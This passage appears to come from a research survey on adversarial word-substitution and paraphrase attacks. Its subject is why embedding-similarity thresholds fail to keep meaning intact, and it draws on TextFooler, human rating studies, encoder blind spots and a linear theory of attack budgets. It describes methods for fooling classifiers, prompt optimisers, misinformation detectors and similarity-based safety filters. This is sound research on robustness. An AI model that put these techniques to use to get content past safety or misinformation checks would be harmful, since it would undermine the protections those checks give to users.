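4. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence, compare sentence vectors from Google's Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), and discard candidates below the threshold.
5. Run the classifier on what is left. If any candidate changes the predicted label, return the one whose sentence vector is closest to the original's. Otherwise, keep the swap that lowers the classifier's confidence most and go on to the next word.

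Take the sentence "their computer animated faces are very expressive", and suppose that a classifier is 95% confident that it is positive. Deleting "expressive" lowers this to 60% and deleting "animated" to 88%, so the search starts with "expressive". Suppose that three replacements reach the sentence check:

| Replacement | Sentence cosine | Confidence in "positive" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| eloquent | 0.95 | 81% |
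| affective | 0.90 | 44% |
| diction | 0.80 | 30% |

A threshold of 0.878 removes "diction", and the search returns "affective", which changes the label. At 0.92 only "eloquent" passes, so the search keeps it and moves on to the word "animated". These figures are invented, but Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler did choose "affective" for this sentence, and "diction" when they turned the sentence filter off. Few readers would accept "affective" as a synonym for "expressive" either, so the filter excluded the worst option but still let a poor one through.

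### How implementations loosen the threshold

Jin and colleagues describe the sentence check as comparing each candidate with the source text, but their pseudocode compares it with the current, already altered text. Hauser and colleagues found that the implementation does this too. The limit therefore applies to each swap separately rather than to the total change. TextFooler's cosine limit of 0.878 allows an angle of 28.6 degrees, so three swaps that each turn the sentence vector by that angle in the same direction could leave a cosine of 0.07 with the original. If the three turns were at right angles to one another, the cosine would be 0.878³, or about 0.68.

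The published averages suggest that this happened. To fool BERT on film-review sentences of about 20 words, TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words, or roughly three per sentence. The finished sentences had an average similarity of only 0.65 to the originals. On SNLI, a set of short sentence pairs, the average was 0.45. With a limit of 0.878 on the complete edit, neither average could have been that low.

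Hauser and colleagues measured how much the choice of threshold matters. The table shows how often versions of TextFooler fooled BERT on news articles and Yelp reviews.

| Sentence threshold | Minimum word cosine | News | Yelp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.878, against the previous version | 0.5 | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.878, against the original | 0.5 | 25.0% | 49.2% |
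| 0.90, against the original | 0.8 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

As first implemented, the sentence filter blocked almost nothing. The same number became a serious obstacle once the program compared every candidate with the original text. (The word threshold is uncertain too. Jin and colleagues give it as 0.7, while Hauser and colleagues list 0.5 for the attack they ran.)

A filter may also encode only a window of words around the latest swap. One swap has a larger effect on a 15-word window than on a long review, so each check becomes stricter. But no window includes two distant swaps, so changes can add up across the text without any check failing.

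Encoding the whole text has the opposite weakness, because each swap lowers the similarity score less in a longer text. In *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021) used an attack that replaced about two words per text in both film reviews, which average 227 words, and Yahoo questions and answers, which average 32. The average USE similarity was 0.997 for the reviews and 0.829 for the Yahoo texts. A threshold of 0.9 would accept nearly all of the reviews but probably reject most of the Yahoo texts.

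Their filter has no fixed threshold and picks the successful candidate with the highest similarity. In a news report about executive pay, it replaced "New York" with "Empire State", which scored 0.988. The next-highest candidate was "AFP", a news agency, which scored 0.972. Both would pass almost any threshold in use, even though "AFP" changes the meaning from a city to a company.

### What readers say about the results

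Jin and colleagues had two native speakers judge how similar 100 altered texts from each of two tasks were to the originals. The average scores were 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for SNLI, with "similar" counted as 1, "ambiguous" as 0.5 and "dissimilar" as 0. Later studies had far less favourable results, and the wording of the question seems to explain much of the difference. Morris and colleagues argue that people call two passages similar if they share most of their words, even when the meaning has changed.

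Morris and colleagues asked crowd workers whether "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning", with the changed characters highlighted. They tested 100 successful attacks for each combination of attack and dataset, and ten workers rated each text from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and an older attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70, both well below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues set as the minimum. In one of TextFooler's texts, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's output changed from positive to negative, which counted as an error, though many readers would also consider the new text negative.

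Hauser and colleagues asked workers to judge individual word swaps, 100 from each of four attacks. Ten workers saw each swap in an 11-word extract and rated it on a seven-point scale. In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, so the researchers added an example to the instructions and stressed that a word must do more than fit the context.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports the largest study, a survey of 378 adults. It used more than 3,000 reviews of up to 50 words, including originals and versions altered by nine attacks. Participants first labelled individual texts as positive or negative. Later they compared altered texts with the originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the meaning had survived.

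Four attacks appear in both studies. In the table, the share of accepted swaps (those rated "somewhat agree" or better) comes from Hauser and colleagues, and the last two columns come from Dyrmishi and colleagues.

| Attack | Minimum sentence cosine | Swaps accepted | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Readers gave the correct label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler | 0.878 | 24% | 2.47 | 85.9% |
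| PWWS | None | 13% | 2.09 | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 0.2 | 7% | 2.07 | 71.1% |
| BAE | 0.936 | 3% | 1.70 | 55.4% |

The attacks rank in the same order on all three human measures, but that order differs from the order of their sentence similarity thresholds. BAE has the strictest threshold and the worst results. Its readers did little better than guessing between the two labels.

The source of the replacement words seems to matter much more. TextFooler takes them from the adjusted word vectors, and PWWS takes them from WordNet, a dictionary of synonyms. BERT-Attack and BAE have BERT fill in a blank, which can change the meaning, since "good" and "bad" fit equally well into "the food was ...". BAE's threshold made it succeed much less often than BERT-Attack (14% of the time on news, compared with 79%), but readers liked the swaps that got through even less.

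Hauser and colleagues estimate that 96 to 99% of the four attacks' successes don't preserve meaning. They calculated this from the ratings of individual swaps, without having anyone read whole texts. If readers accept 24% of swaps, the chance that two swaps are both acceptable is 0.24², or about 6%, and for three it is about 1%. Averaging over the number of swaps per text, about 4% of TextFooler's successes and 1% of BAE's preserve meaning. The calculation assumes that swaps are independent and that one unacceptable swap is enough to change a text's meaning.

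That standard is strict if only the correct answer has to stay the same. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants labelled 86% of TextFooler's texts correctly, close to the 89% for unaltered texts. Across all nine attacks, they labelled 72% correctly. By this measure, most of TextFooler's examples expose a classifier mistake, even though readers rated their meaning at only 2.47 out of 4.

Altered texts also tend to look odd. Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey suspected 60% of them of being computer-altered, compared with 21% of the originals. They were much more suspicious of unclear texts, suspecting 87% of those they found least clear and 26% of those they found very clear. Morris and colleagues got similar overall figures for TextFooler, where readers correctly identified altered sentences in 570 of 1,000 judgments and wrongly suspected originals in 186 of 1,000.

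The same survey casts doubt on limiting the number of changed words. Texts with more changes looked more suspicious and kept less of their meaning, but participants were no more likely to mislabel them, and one badly chosen word is enough to reverse a review's sentiment.

Swaps are harder to notice in long documents. When *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested altered academic papers, readers had trouble finding synonym swaps even after being told that someone had attacked the text. A swap can also read naturally but change the meaning, as when "winter's day" replaces "summer's day".

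### Stricter thresholds and better encoders

A natural reply is that the thresholds were simply too low. Morris and colleagues tested this by setting them from human ratings. Workers first judged whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning. After comparing the answers with the words' cosines, the researchers chose a minimum of 0.9. They then generated texts with sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had ten workers rate 100 texts at each level. At 0.98 the workers agreed, on average, that the meaning had survived. (This sentence encoder was a version of BERT, so the figure isn't directly comparable with TextFooler's 0.878 on USE.)

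With both thresholds and a grammar checker in place, the same search gave these results:

| Dataset | Meaning rating (1–5), before → after | Attack success, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |

Readers also found it harder to tell the altered sentences from originals. Their accuracy fell from 69.2% to 58.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

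The word threshold reduced success the most. Removing it raised success on these datasets to between 53 and 87%, even though every text still had to reach a sentence cosine of 0.98. Removing the sentence threshold raised success only to between 23 and 45%, and removing the grammar check made almost no difference.

Loose thresholds had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but when Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same constraints, GeneticAttack did slightly better. It had scored lower because its original constraints were stricter, including a minimum word cosine of 0.75 where TextFooler used 0.5.

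Hauser and colleagues object that thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 also reject good rewordings. In their data, the chance that readers accept a swap rises steadily with both kinds of cosine, so some acceptable swaps fall below any cut-off. It is reasonable to set a threshold where an average reader accepts a swap, but it won't cleanly separate texts that keep their meaning from texts that don't.

Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, blame the encoder instead. They argue that USE learns largely from the contexts words appear in, and opposites appear in similar contexts. Their replacement, SPE, averages the sentence vectors of seven small classifiers trained on labelled data, so words associated with different labels end up further apart.

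Five fluent English speakers rated up to 100 text pairs per setting on a scale of 1 to 4. Pairs with an average rating of at least 2.5 counted as having the same meaning. The table gives TextFooler's success rate as a program would measure it, then the rate after removing texts that failed this check.

| Dataset | With USE, before → after the check | With SPE, before → after the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
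| Offensive tweets | 75.4% → 20.4% | 68.3% → 30.7% |
| Hate-speech tweets | 69.1% → 27.0% | 65.6% → 45.9% |
| Film-review sentences | 96.4% → 41.5% | 89.0% → 61.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5% → 7.2% | 87.4% → 36.7% |

With USE, readers rejected between 57 and 92% of the supposed successes, so the paper's summary figure of "up to 70%" is too low for Yelp. With SPE they rejected 30 to 58%, which is a real improvement but still too many for users to rely on the filter.

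SPE's training data may also have improved its results on the reviews. One of its seven classifiers was trained on Yelp reviews and another on film-review sentiment, which are two of the four test tasks. SPE also improved the results on both sets of tweets, so the overlap can't explain all of the improvement. But an encoder trained on sentiment labels may track sentiment more than meaning. For example, SPE gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so tasty" a cosine of 0.95.

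Herel and colleagues also tried Morris and colleagues' stricter version of the attack. With USE, it succeeded on only 0.3% of the film-review sentences, while the looser version had produced examples that readers accepted for 41.5% of them. The strict settings had removed nearly all the acceptable attacks along with the bad ones. The 41.5% may be generous, because Herel and colleagues asked readers about "similar meaning", the kind of wording that Morris and colleagues consider too lenient. With SPE, the strict version succeeded on 12.6% of the sentences, or 11.8% counting only examples that readers accepted.

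Stricter filters and better encoders can thus yield valid attacks, which prove that the classifiers make real mistakes. But neither provides a similarity score above which human readers are unnecessary, except perhaps at settings so strict that the search rarely finds an attack.

### Why a search makes a filter look worse

A filter that works well on ordinary pairs of texts can fail badly inside a search, because the search favors candidates that change the classifier's prediction, and the filter's mistakes are more likely to do that. Suppose 20 candidates pass the filter and 18 of them preserve the meaning, so the filter is right about 90% of them. A good classifier should change its prediction when the meaning changes. Suppose it does so for 80% of the candidates whose meaning changed, and wrongly does so for 2% of the others. On average, 1.6 of the two bad candidates and 0.36 of the 18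 good ones change the prediction, so about 82% of the "successful attacks" no longer mean the same thing as the original.

A more robust classifier raises the share of spoiled texts among the successes. If the classifier changes its answer for only 0.5% of the harmless candidates, that share reaches about 95%.

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an entry in a contest on fooling misinformation detectors. The attack did well on automatic scores, but human judges found that only 7% of the texts they checked had kept their meaning. They classed 63% as changed and 30% as nonsense. Of these texts, 96% targeted an adversarially trained classifier. The attack also deletes words, which probably explains much of the nonsense.

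Bad examples also harm training. When Morris and colleagues added TextFooler's altered film-review sentences to BERT's training data, BERT's accuracy on normal sentences fell slightly, while adding the much smaller set from their strict version raised it slightly. A loose text filter, like an oversized norm ball, lets in examples whose correct answer has changed.

### When language models write the rewordings

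Language models can reword a whole sentence instead of forcing an awkward synonym into a fixed slot. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) describes an attack that rewords paper abstracts, under a similarity requirement, to influence the scores a language model gives the papers. Human readers rated the results about as close to the original meaning as ordinary paraphrases. The researchers also tried PAIR, a jailbreak method that repeatedly rewrites a request without a similarity requirement, and its rewrites averaged below 1 on a scale from 0 to 2. A similarity requirement can therefore make a large difference when the model doing the rewording can paraphrase well.

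*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes a setup in which one language model rewrites a sentence and another scores its similarity to the original from 1 to 10. The first model then gets the score as feedback for its next attempt. According to the paper, a higher similarity threshold keeps the text closer to the original but leads to fewer successes within a limited number of rounds.

*Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the similarity threshold as a target, not just a minimum. The paper studies prompt optimisers, tools that rewrite a user's prompt before a model answers it. At the end of each clause, its program compares the altered text so far with the same part of the original, aiming for a similarity of 0.80. If the score is too low, the program chooses more probable replacement words. If the score is too high, for example 0.97, it chooses less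 probable words to move the text further from the original, whereas an ordinary filter would leave the text alone.

The program controls similarity fairly loosely. It makes a correction only after the score has missed the target by more than 0.15 at three checkpoints in a row, so a similarity between 0.65 and 0.95 doesn't trigger one.

Lowering the target from 0.80 to 0.30 reduced the attack's success on GPT-4 from 91% to 55%. If 0.80 were only a limit, loosening it would only add options, so a thorough search could not do worse. Success on the mathematics questions also depended on the feedback, and was 36% when the program always took the middle candidate from its list. But the accuracies behind these figures would fit a test of only 40 questions, in which case 91% means that ten of 11 correct answers became wrong.

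Zhang and colleagues' published example preserves the meaning. In a question about a hotel, "works" becomes "is employed" and "single rooms" becomes "single accommodations", and the correct answer stays the same. For their other rewordings, the main evidence that the meaning is preserved is the similarity score. That score comes from the same BERT model that proposes the replacements, so any confusion between related words could affect both the replacements and their scores. The models were also instructed to answer without intermediate steps, and GPT-4 got only 27.5% of the original questions right. Ordinary paraphrases might have changed many of its answers too, as they did in Faghih and colleagues' experiments.

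### When models judge the rewordings

Newer encoders still need calibration. *SPARTA* (2025), which tests image models with reworded instructions, tuned a cosine threshold for Qwen3-Embedding-8B on human-labelled pairs. It added the threshold because a language model's own check let too many bad paraphrases through. At the chosen threshold of 0.825, precision was 0.671, so about a third of the accepted pairs were not paraphrases according to the labels.

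Checking whether each text follows logically from the other seems to work better than comparing their embeddings. *D-Judge* (2026), a defence that rewrites a chat model's replies to disrupt jailbreaks spread over several turns, uses a model trained for such inferences. On 100 rewritten replies, this model's verdicts matched human judgments better than embedding similarity did, and people agreed with 90% of its approvals. Two texts on the same topic can have similar embeddings even if one leaves out a crucial step, but the logical check can detect the omission because the fuller text doesn't follow from the shorter one. The annotators were asked only whether both replies contained the same amount of actionable information, and such a narrow question may have made agreement easier.

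Another weakness of language models as judges is that they may approve a text because hardly anything in it has changed. *perturber* (2026), a service that rewords test questions, therefore reports the judge's verdicts on 313 pairs together with the edit distance, the share of the text that has changed. The median was 0.13 for character-level changes and up to 0.52 for rewrites by a language model. A verdict of "same meaning" is much more informative at 0.52 than at 0.13.

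Disagreement between people limits how closely even a very good judge can match them. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two annotators and a language model judged whether 150 altered texts were equivalent to the originals. The model's kappa was 0.68 with one annotator and 0.64 with the other, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.63.

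*CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), an attack that rewords false claims to get them past misinformation detectors, reported a similar figure of 0.61 for annotator agreement on equivalence. The same annotators agreed perfectly on whether the claims were coherent. They disagreed about shifts in nuance and emphasis, which a single cut-off on a similarity score must still classify as equivalent or not.

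## Why one model's similarity score does not fix meaning for another

When a similarity threshold is applied to reworded text, a sentence encoder measures how much the text has changed, but another model, such as a chat model or a classifier, receives it. The threshold can keep the second model's response stable only if the encoder's score reflects every change that affects that response. Human readers often rejected texts that had passed such a threshold, and tests of the encoders help explain why.

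### Antonyms that score like synonyms

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested USE, TextFooler's sentence encoder, on news articles that the attack had altered. They went back to the original articles, replaced between one and ten of the words that TextFooler had changed, and compared the two versions in a 15-word window around the latest swap. They used six kinds of replacement:

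- synonyms in the right sense, such as "commend" for "recommend" in a film review
- synonyms in another sense, such as "urge"
- other forms of the same word, such as "recommends"
- antonyms
- random common words
- random rare words

On average, antonyms scored about as high as synonyms, whether or not the synonym had the right sense. Other forms of the same word scored highest. Even swapping in random common words kept the cosine at roughly 0.80 or above, while attacks often set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower. The scores for individual sentences overlapped so much that no threshold could separate good swaps from bad ones. Encoding the whole text instead of a window raised all the scores.

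The filter matters because most candidate words are poor replacements. For each word that TextFooler had changed, Chiang and Lee looked up the 30 nearest words in the adjusted word vectors that the attack uses. According to WordNet, an average of 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense, and about one was a synonym in another sense. PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet but ignores word senses. Of its 26,600 swaps, 75% used a synonym in the wrong sense and 20% used one in the right sense, which may be why Hauser and colleagues' readers accepted so few of PWWS's swaps.

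A cosine limit on word vectors separates antonyms from right-sense synonyms almost perfectly, with a score of 0.98 where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But it scores only 0.63 on synonyms in the wrong sense, and 0.43 on other forms of the same word, which tend to be closer to the original than real synonyms are. Raising the limit therefore favours changes of word form. In the strict version of TextFooler by Morris and colleagues, "Recall Vote" became "Recall Voted". The grammar checker was supposed to catch such errors, but when Chiang and Lee deliberately put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, it reported an average of only 0.97 errors. The strict version's high ratings for preserving meaning may therefore come partly from edits that damage the grammar without changing the meaning.

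Two small models fine-tuned on human similarity ratings separated antonyms from synonyms more clearly than USE did, although the site that hosts one of them marks it as deprecated for producing low-quality embeddings. Two stronger general-purpose encoders, one of them trained on a billion text pairs, behaved much like USE. An encoder's overall quality is therefore a poor guide to how well it would work as a filter.

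### Unsafe prompts and their harmless neighbours

"What's the best way to gut a fish?" is a harmless question, but replacing "fish" with "human" makes it unsafe. *Safe-Embed* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) used pairs like this to test sentence encoders. Some safety systems store the vectors of known unsafe prompts and block any new prompt that is too similar to one of them. Such a system will block the fish question if the encoder places it too close to the unsafe version.

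Raw cosines from different encoders are hard to compare. Among the 11 encoders that Kim and colleagues tested, the average cosine between two randomly chosen prompts ranged from 0.09 to 0.72. They therefore rescaled the scores:

normalised similarity = (cosine − average for random pairs) / (1 − average for random pairs)

On this scale, a typical random pair scores 0 and two identical texts score 1. The first test used 250 pairs of ten types. Averaged over the encoders, pairs about history scored highest (0.64), such as a question about why Hitler attacked Poland and one about why he was right to do so. Pairs that differed in context came next (0.59), such as stealing a car in a video game and stealing one in real life. Pairs whose difference depended on figurative language scored lowest (0.36), so the encoders detect some of these differences.

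For the second test, GPT-4 turned each of 939 unsafe prompts into five safe ones, with instructions to change only a small part. Kim and colleagues kept the safe version closest to the original. The average normalised similarity ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the encoder. These figures may understate the problem, because GPT-4 seems to have made larger changes than instructed. In the published example, it changed "How can I cause the most pain to a human?" to "What are the best methods for pain relief?"

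Larger Sentence-T5 models separated the pairs better than smaller ones, with average similarity falling from 0.68 to 0.60. Training on contradictory sentences didn't help in the one direct comparison, where average similarity was 0.73 for the SimCSE encoder trained on them and 0.68 for the version trained without them.

The rescaling also shows why a threshold for one encoder can't simply carry over to another. SBERT-all and the smallest Sentence-T5 model both gave the pairs in the second test a normalised similarity of 0.682. Their averages for random pairs are 0.092 and 0.721, so the raw cosines are:

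SBERT-all: 0.682 · (1 − 0.092) + 0.092 = 0.71

Sentence-T5: 0.682 · (1 − 0.721) + 0.721 = 0.91

A threshold of 0.85 would count the average pair as different with the first encoder and as the same with the second.

*Automated Keyword Generation Using LLMs in a High-Volume Data Virtualization Service* (2026) found a similar gap between two newer encoders. The chance level for similarity between keyword sets was 0.62 to 0.64 with a Qwen encoder and 0.28 to 0.31 with MiniLM. After rescaling, the two encoders' scores agreed to within 0.03 for every workflow, though the encoders occasionally ranked two experimental conditions in opposite orders. Rescaling makes the scores comparable, but it can't restore a distinction that neither encoder captures. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a simple check for whether an encoder's geometry makes its cosines reliable.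 Anisotropy means that the vectors crowd into a few directions, which raises the cosine of unrelated texts.

### Negation in newer encoders

Encoders have long represented negation poorly. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" get vectors with high cosine similarity. It attributes this to encoders learning from contexts that opposites share, the same explanation Herel and colleagues gave for USE. To address the problem, the paper fine-tunes encoders on contrasting sentences written by a language model.

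Encoders still had trouble with negation in 2025. In an example from *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025), GTE-large-en-v1.5 gave a reference answer and its negation the second-highest similarity score of all the sentence pairs compared. The highest score was for the reference answer and a language model's conclusion. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) calls this weakness "negation blindness" and cites earlier experiments in which BERT and two related models still handled negation poorly after fine-tuning on extra negated sentences.

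*ALEE* (2026) tests multilingual encoders on pairs of sentences in which a small edit changes the meaning. Its results suggest that explicit negation is now one of the easier changes to detect. On all three datasets, the encoders detected negation more reliably than antonyms, swapped roles (who did what to whom) or the replacement of a word by a more general one. No encoder was perfect. One of the two best was LaBSE, a 2020 model whose training included deliberately difficult wrong matches, so the choice of training examples may matter more than a model's age.

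A filter also needs more than a correct ranking of sentences, because an encoder may place a true paraphrase above a negated sentence and still give both a cosine above 0.85. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) shows how this can happen in models that match texts with images. Adding "not" moved the text vector by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts, so the word clearly affected the encoding. But if both vectors have length 1, a distance of 0.31 corresponds to a cosine of 1 − 0.31²/2 = 0.95, which would pass most thresholds. A single similarity score doesn't distinguish a reversal of meaning from a stylistic change that moves the vector equally far.

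The problem is smaller now for plain negation, but these tests give no reason to trust a cosine threshold with antonyms or swapped roles. SPARTA's results with the newer Qwen3 encoder support the same conclusion.

### Unrelated texts that score as similar

An attacker can also exploit an encoder's blind spots deliberately. Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, searched for texts that have little to do with a given sentence but that a model judges to be similar to it. Their program works like this:

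1. It represents each position in the new text by a mixture of all the words in the vocabulary, after removing the original's content words and the 500 to 2,000 words most similar to it.
2. It adjusts the mixtures by gradient ascent to raise the similarity score.
3. It replaces the mixtures with real words, one position at a time, keeping the combinations that score highest.
4. It starts again from the resulting text until the score stops rising.

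One version has no readability constraint and produces nonsense. Another chooses words to which a language model also assigns high probability, so its texts are more fluent. The table compares both with real paraphrases. A score above 0.5 means that the model classifies the two texts as paraphrases.

| Model and dataset | Average score, real paraphrases | Nonsense: average score, accepted | More fluent text: average score, accepted |
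| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, Microsoft paraphrase corpus | 0.87 | 0.93, 97.8% | 0.78, 98.6% |
| RoBERTa, Quora questions | 0.90 | 0.98, 97.3% | 0.88, 88.8% |

The nonsense scored higher than the real paraphrases. For a question about whether cannabis oil cures cancer or the sellers are hoaxing, the program produced "Pay off your mortgage der Seller chem Wad marijuana scarcity prince", which the model accepted with at least 99% confidence. (The words "Seller" and "marijuana" show that the removal of related words was incomplete.)

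These two models read both texts together, whereas a cosine filter encodes them separately. Song and colleagues also attacked a system that encodes texts separately and chooses the best of 20 replies in a conversation. It ranked the nonsense first 99.8% of the time and the more fluent texts 86% of the time. The weakness therefore extends beyond models that read the texts together, although this system uses dot products, so vector length may have contributed.

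A filter that rejects improbable text can remove 90% of the nonsense while removing almost no real sentences from the paraphrase datasets. It works much less well on the more fluent texts, where removing 90% would also remove 95% of the real sentences in the Microsoft corpus and 21% of the Quora questions.

Of the nonsense texts built against one BERT model, 64.5% also fooled another BERT model trained with a different random seed, but none fooled RoBERTa. The high scores came from peculiarities of the attacked model and similar models, so a filter could catch more of these texts by requiring two unrelated encoders to agree. But an attacker who knew about both encoders could include both in the search. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) define admissible prompts by their cosine distance from a seed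 prompt, and warn that an adversary could game this measure with prompts that score as close but differ in meaning.

### When the cosine itself is arbitrary

In some models, the cosine between two vectors depends on a choice of scale that does not affect what the model does. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) proved this for a type of recommender system that predicts how much a user will like an item from the dot product of the user's and the item's embeddings.

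Suppose two films have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has the embedding (2, 1). The recommender's predictions are 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1, and the cosine between the films is 0. Multiplying each film's first number by 3 and dividing the user's by 3 changes the films to (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the user to (2/3, 1). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the cosine between the films is now (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Dividing each film's first number by 3 instead, and multiplying the user's by 3, gives a cosine of −0.8. The cosine can therefore make the two films look very similar, unrelated or nearly opposite while the recommender's predictions stay the same.

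The penalty used in training to keep the numbers small determines whether the scale is fixed. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two sets of embeddings, every such rescaling is equally good. Steck and colleagues found a valid solution in which every pair of different items has a cosine of 0. If the penalty applies to each set separately, the cosines are unique, though they may still not be the best measure of similarity. Steck and colleagues prove these results only for linear models, but they expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, which combine several penalties.

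*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) attributes this problem to the training objective, not to the cosine. A suitable objective that keeps all vectors at length 1 removes the freedom to rescale them. Encoders such as EmbeddingGemma 2, which output vectors of length 1 and learn by comparing them, should therefore largely avoid the problem. TSA's cosine bound on token embeddings is more likely to have it, because a language model learns to predict text, which doesn't require the cosine between two prompt matrices to be meaningful. Even a uniquely determined cosine can give antonyms a high similarity score.

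### One model sets the budget, another reads the text

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari provide a theory of how far an edit can move one model's vectors while barely changing another's. The attacker tries to move the vector inside the reading model as far as possible while moving the encoder's output by at most η. The theory treats small rewordings as continuous directions, which is an approximation because real text changes in whole words.

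Let u be a list of numbers that describes a small edit. For small enough edits, both models respond almost linearly. The encoder's vector moves by J_P·u and the reading model's by J_M·u, where J_P and J_M are matrices of derivatives. The squared distances are then

encoder: uᵀBu, with B = J_PᵀJ_P

reading model: uᵀAu, with A = J_MᵀJ_M

The attacker's problem is to maximise uᵀAu subject to uᵀBu ≤ η². The solution takes four steps:

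1. The best edit uses the whole budget. If some were left over, making u longer would move both vectors further and still be allowed.
2. At the best edit, the gradients of the two squared distances point along the same line, so Au = μBu for some number μ. Otherwise the attacker could change u slightly, stay within the budget and gain distance.
3. Multiplying both sides by uᵀ gives uᵀAu = μ·uᵀBu = μη².
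4. The attacker therefore wants the largest μ for which the equation has a solution. This is λ*, the top generalised eigenvalue of the pair (A, B), and the largest distance is η√λ*.

For example, let A = diag(9, 1), B = diag(0.25, 1) and η = 0.2, where diag(a, b) is the matrix with a and b on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the first direction, the encoder halves every change and the reading model triples the same change. In the second, both leave changes as they are. The generalised eigenvalues are 9/0.25 = 36 and 1/1 = 1, so λ* = 36 and the largest movement is 0.2 · √36 = 1.2.

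| Edit u | Movement in the encoder | Cosine reported by the encoder | Movement in the reading model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.4, 0) | 0.2 | 0.98 | 1.2 |
| (0, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.2 |

The encoder gives both edits the same score, but one moves the reading model six times as far as the other. To limit the reading model's movement to 0.2 in every direction, the budget would have to shrink to 0.033, a cosine of 0.9994. That threshold would also reject most of the harmless edits in the second direction, much as the strictest text filters rejected good rewordings.

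If the encoder were ten times less sensitive in the first direction, the largest movement would grow to 12. If it were completely insensitive in that direction, the budget would set no limit within this approximation, much as a nearest-token check set almost no limit on what Khashabi and colleagues' soft prompts could do. An encoder is close to this case if its output barely changes when a word is replaced with its antonym or two roles are swapped. Since λ* depends on both models and on the text, a threshold that works for one chat model may fail for its successor.

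A large movement doesn't always change the answer. A simple classifier looks at the vector's position along one direction w, and its prediction changes when the vector crosses a boundary at some distance γ. Within the budget, the attacker can move the vector along w by at most η√Σ, where

Σ = wᵀ J_M B⁻¹ J_Mᵀ w

The smallest budget that changes the prediction is therefore Z = γ/√Σ. In the example, with γ = 0.5, a classifier that uses only the first direction has Σ = 36 and Z = 0.083, so an edit with a cosine of 0.9965 can reach the boundary. A classifier that uses only the second direction has Σ = 1 and Z = 0.5, so an edit must lower the cosine to 0.875. Σ never exceeds λ*, so λ* is a safe substitute when the classifier's direction is unknown, though using it may greatly underestimate Z.

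### The theory on a financial classifier

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the theory on FinBERT, which labels financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. The encoder was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small general-purpose model. They drew 200 sentences at random from a set whose labels all annotators had agreed on, and kept the 190 that FinBERT labelled correctly.

The directions of change were defined in two ways. One mixes small amounts of other words into each position of the sentence and measures both models' responses along 32 random directions. The other uses real paraphrases from an existing method for attacking financial classifiers. This worked for 185 sentences, with a median of 35 paraphrases per sentence.

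Σ stayed below λ* for every sentence, as the theory requires, and usually far below it. The median ratio of λ* to Σ was about 112 with word mixtures and about 30 with paraphrases. Both quantities are squares, so in distance the worst direction moved FinBERT's vector about 11 times (word mixtures) or 5 times (paraphrases) as far as an edit could move it along the direction that decides the label. The paper's term for this gap is slack.

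The attackability curve gives the share of sentences whose label the theory predicts will change within each budget. It rose to about 76% with word mixtures and 97% with paraphrases, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The theory also provides upper limits on these curves, but they were nearly useless, since a limit of 100% holds for any classifier. The limit based on λ* reached 100% almost immediately, and the one based on Σ reached it at a budget of about 0.2.

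The linear approximation is also accurate only for small edits. In the test with word mixtures, it matched the actual movement up to a budget of about 0.03 and overestimated it beyond that. No generated paraphrase was within a budget of 0.25, so the theory was most accurate for edits much smaller than any of the rewordings in the experiment.

Z did considerably better at ranking sentences. It separated sentences that flipped within the median budget from those that didn't with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that if one takes a random sentence from each group, the one that flipped has the lower Z 91% of the time. The rank correlation between Z and the smallest budget at which a paraphrase changed the label was 0.58. Every actual budget was larger than the predicted one, so Z can help find fragile sentences but can't predict how large a change they will withstand.

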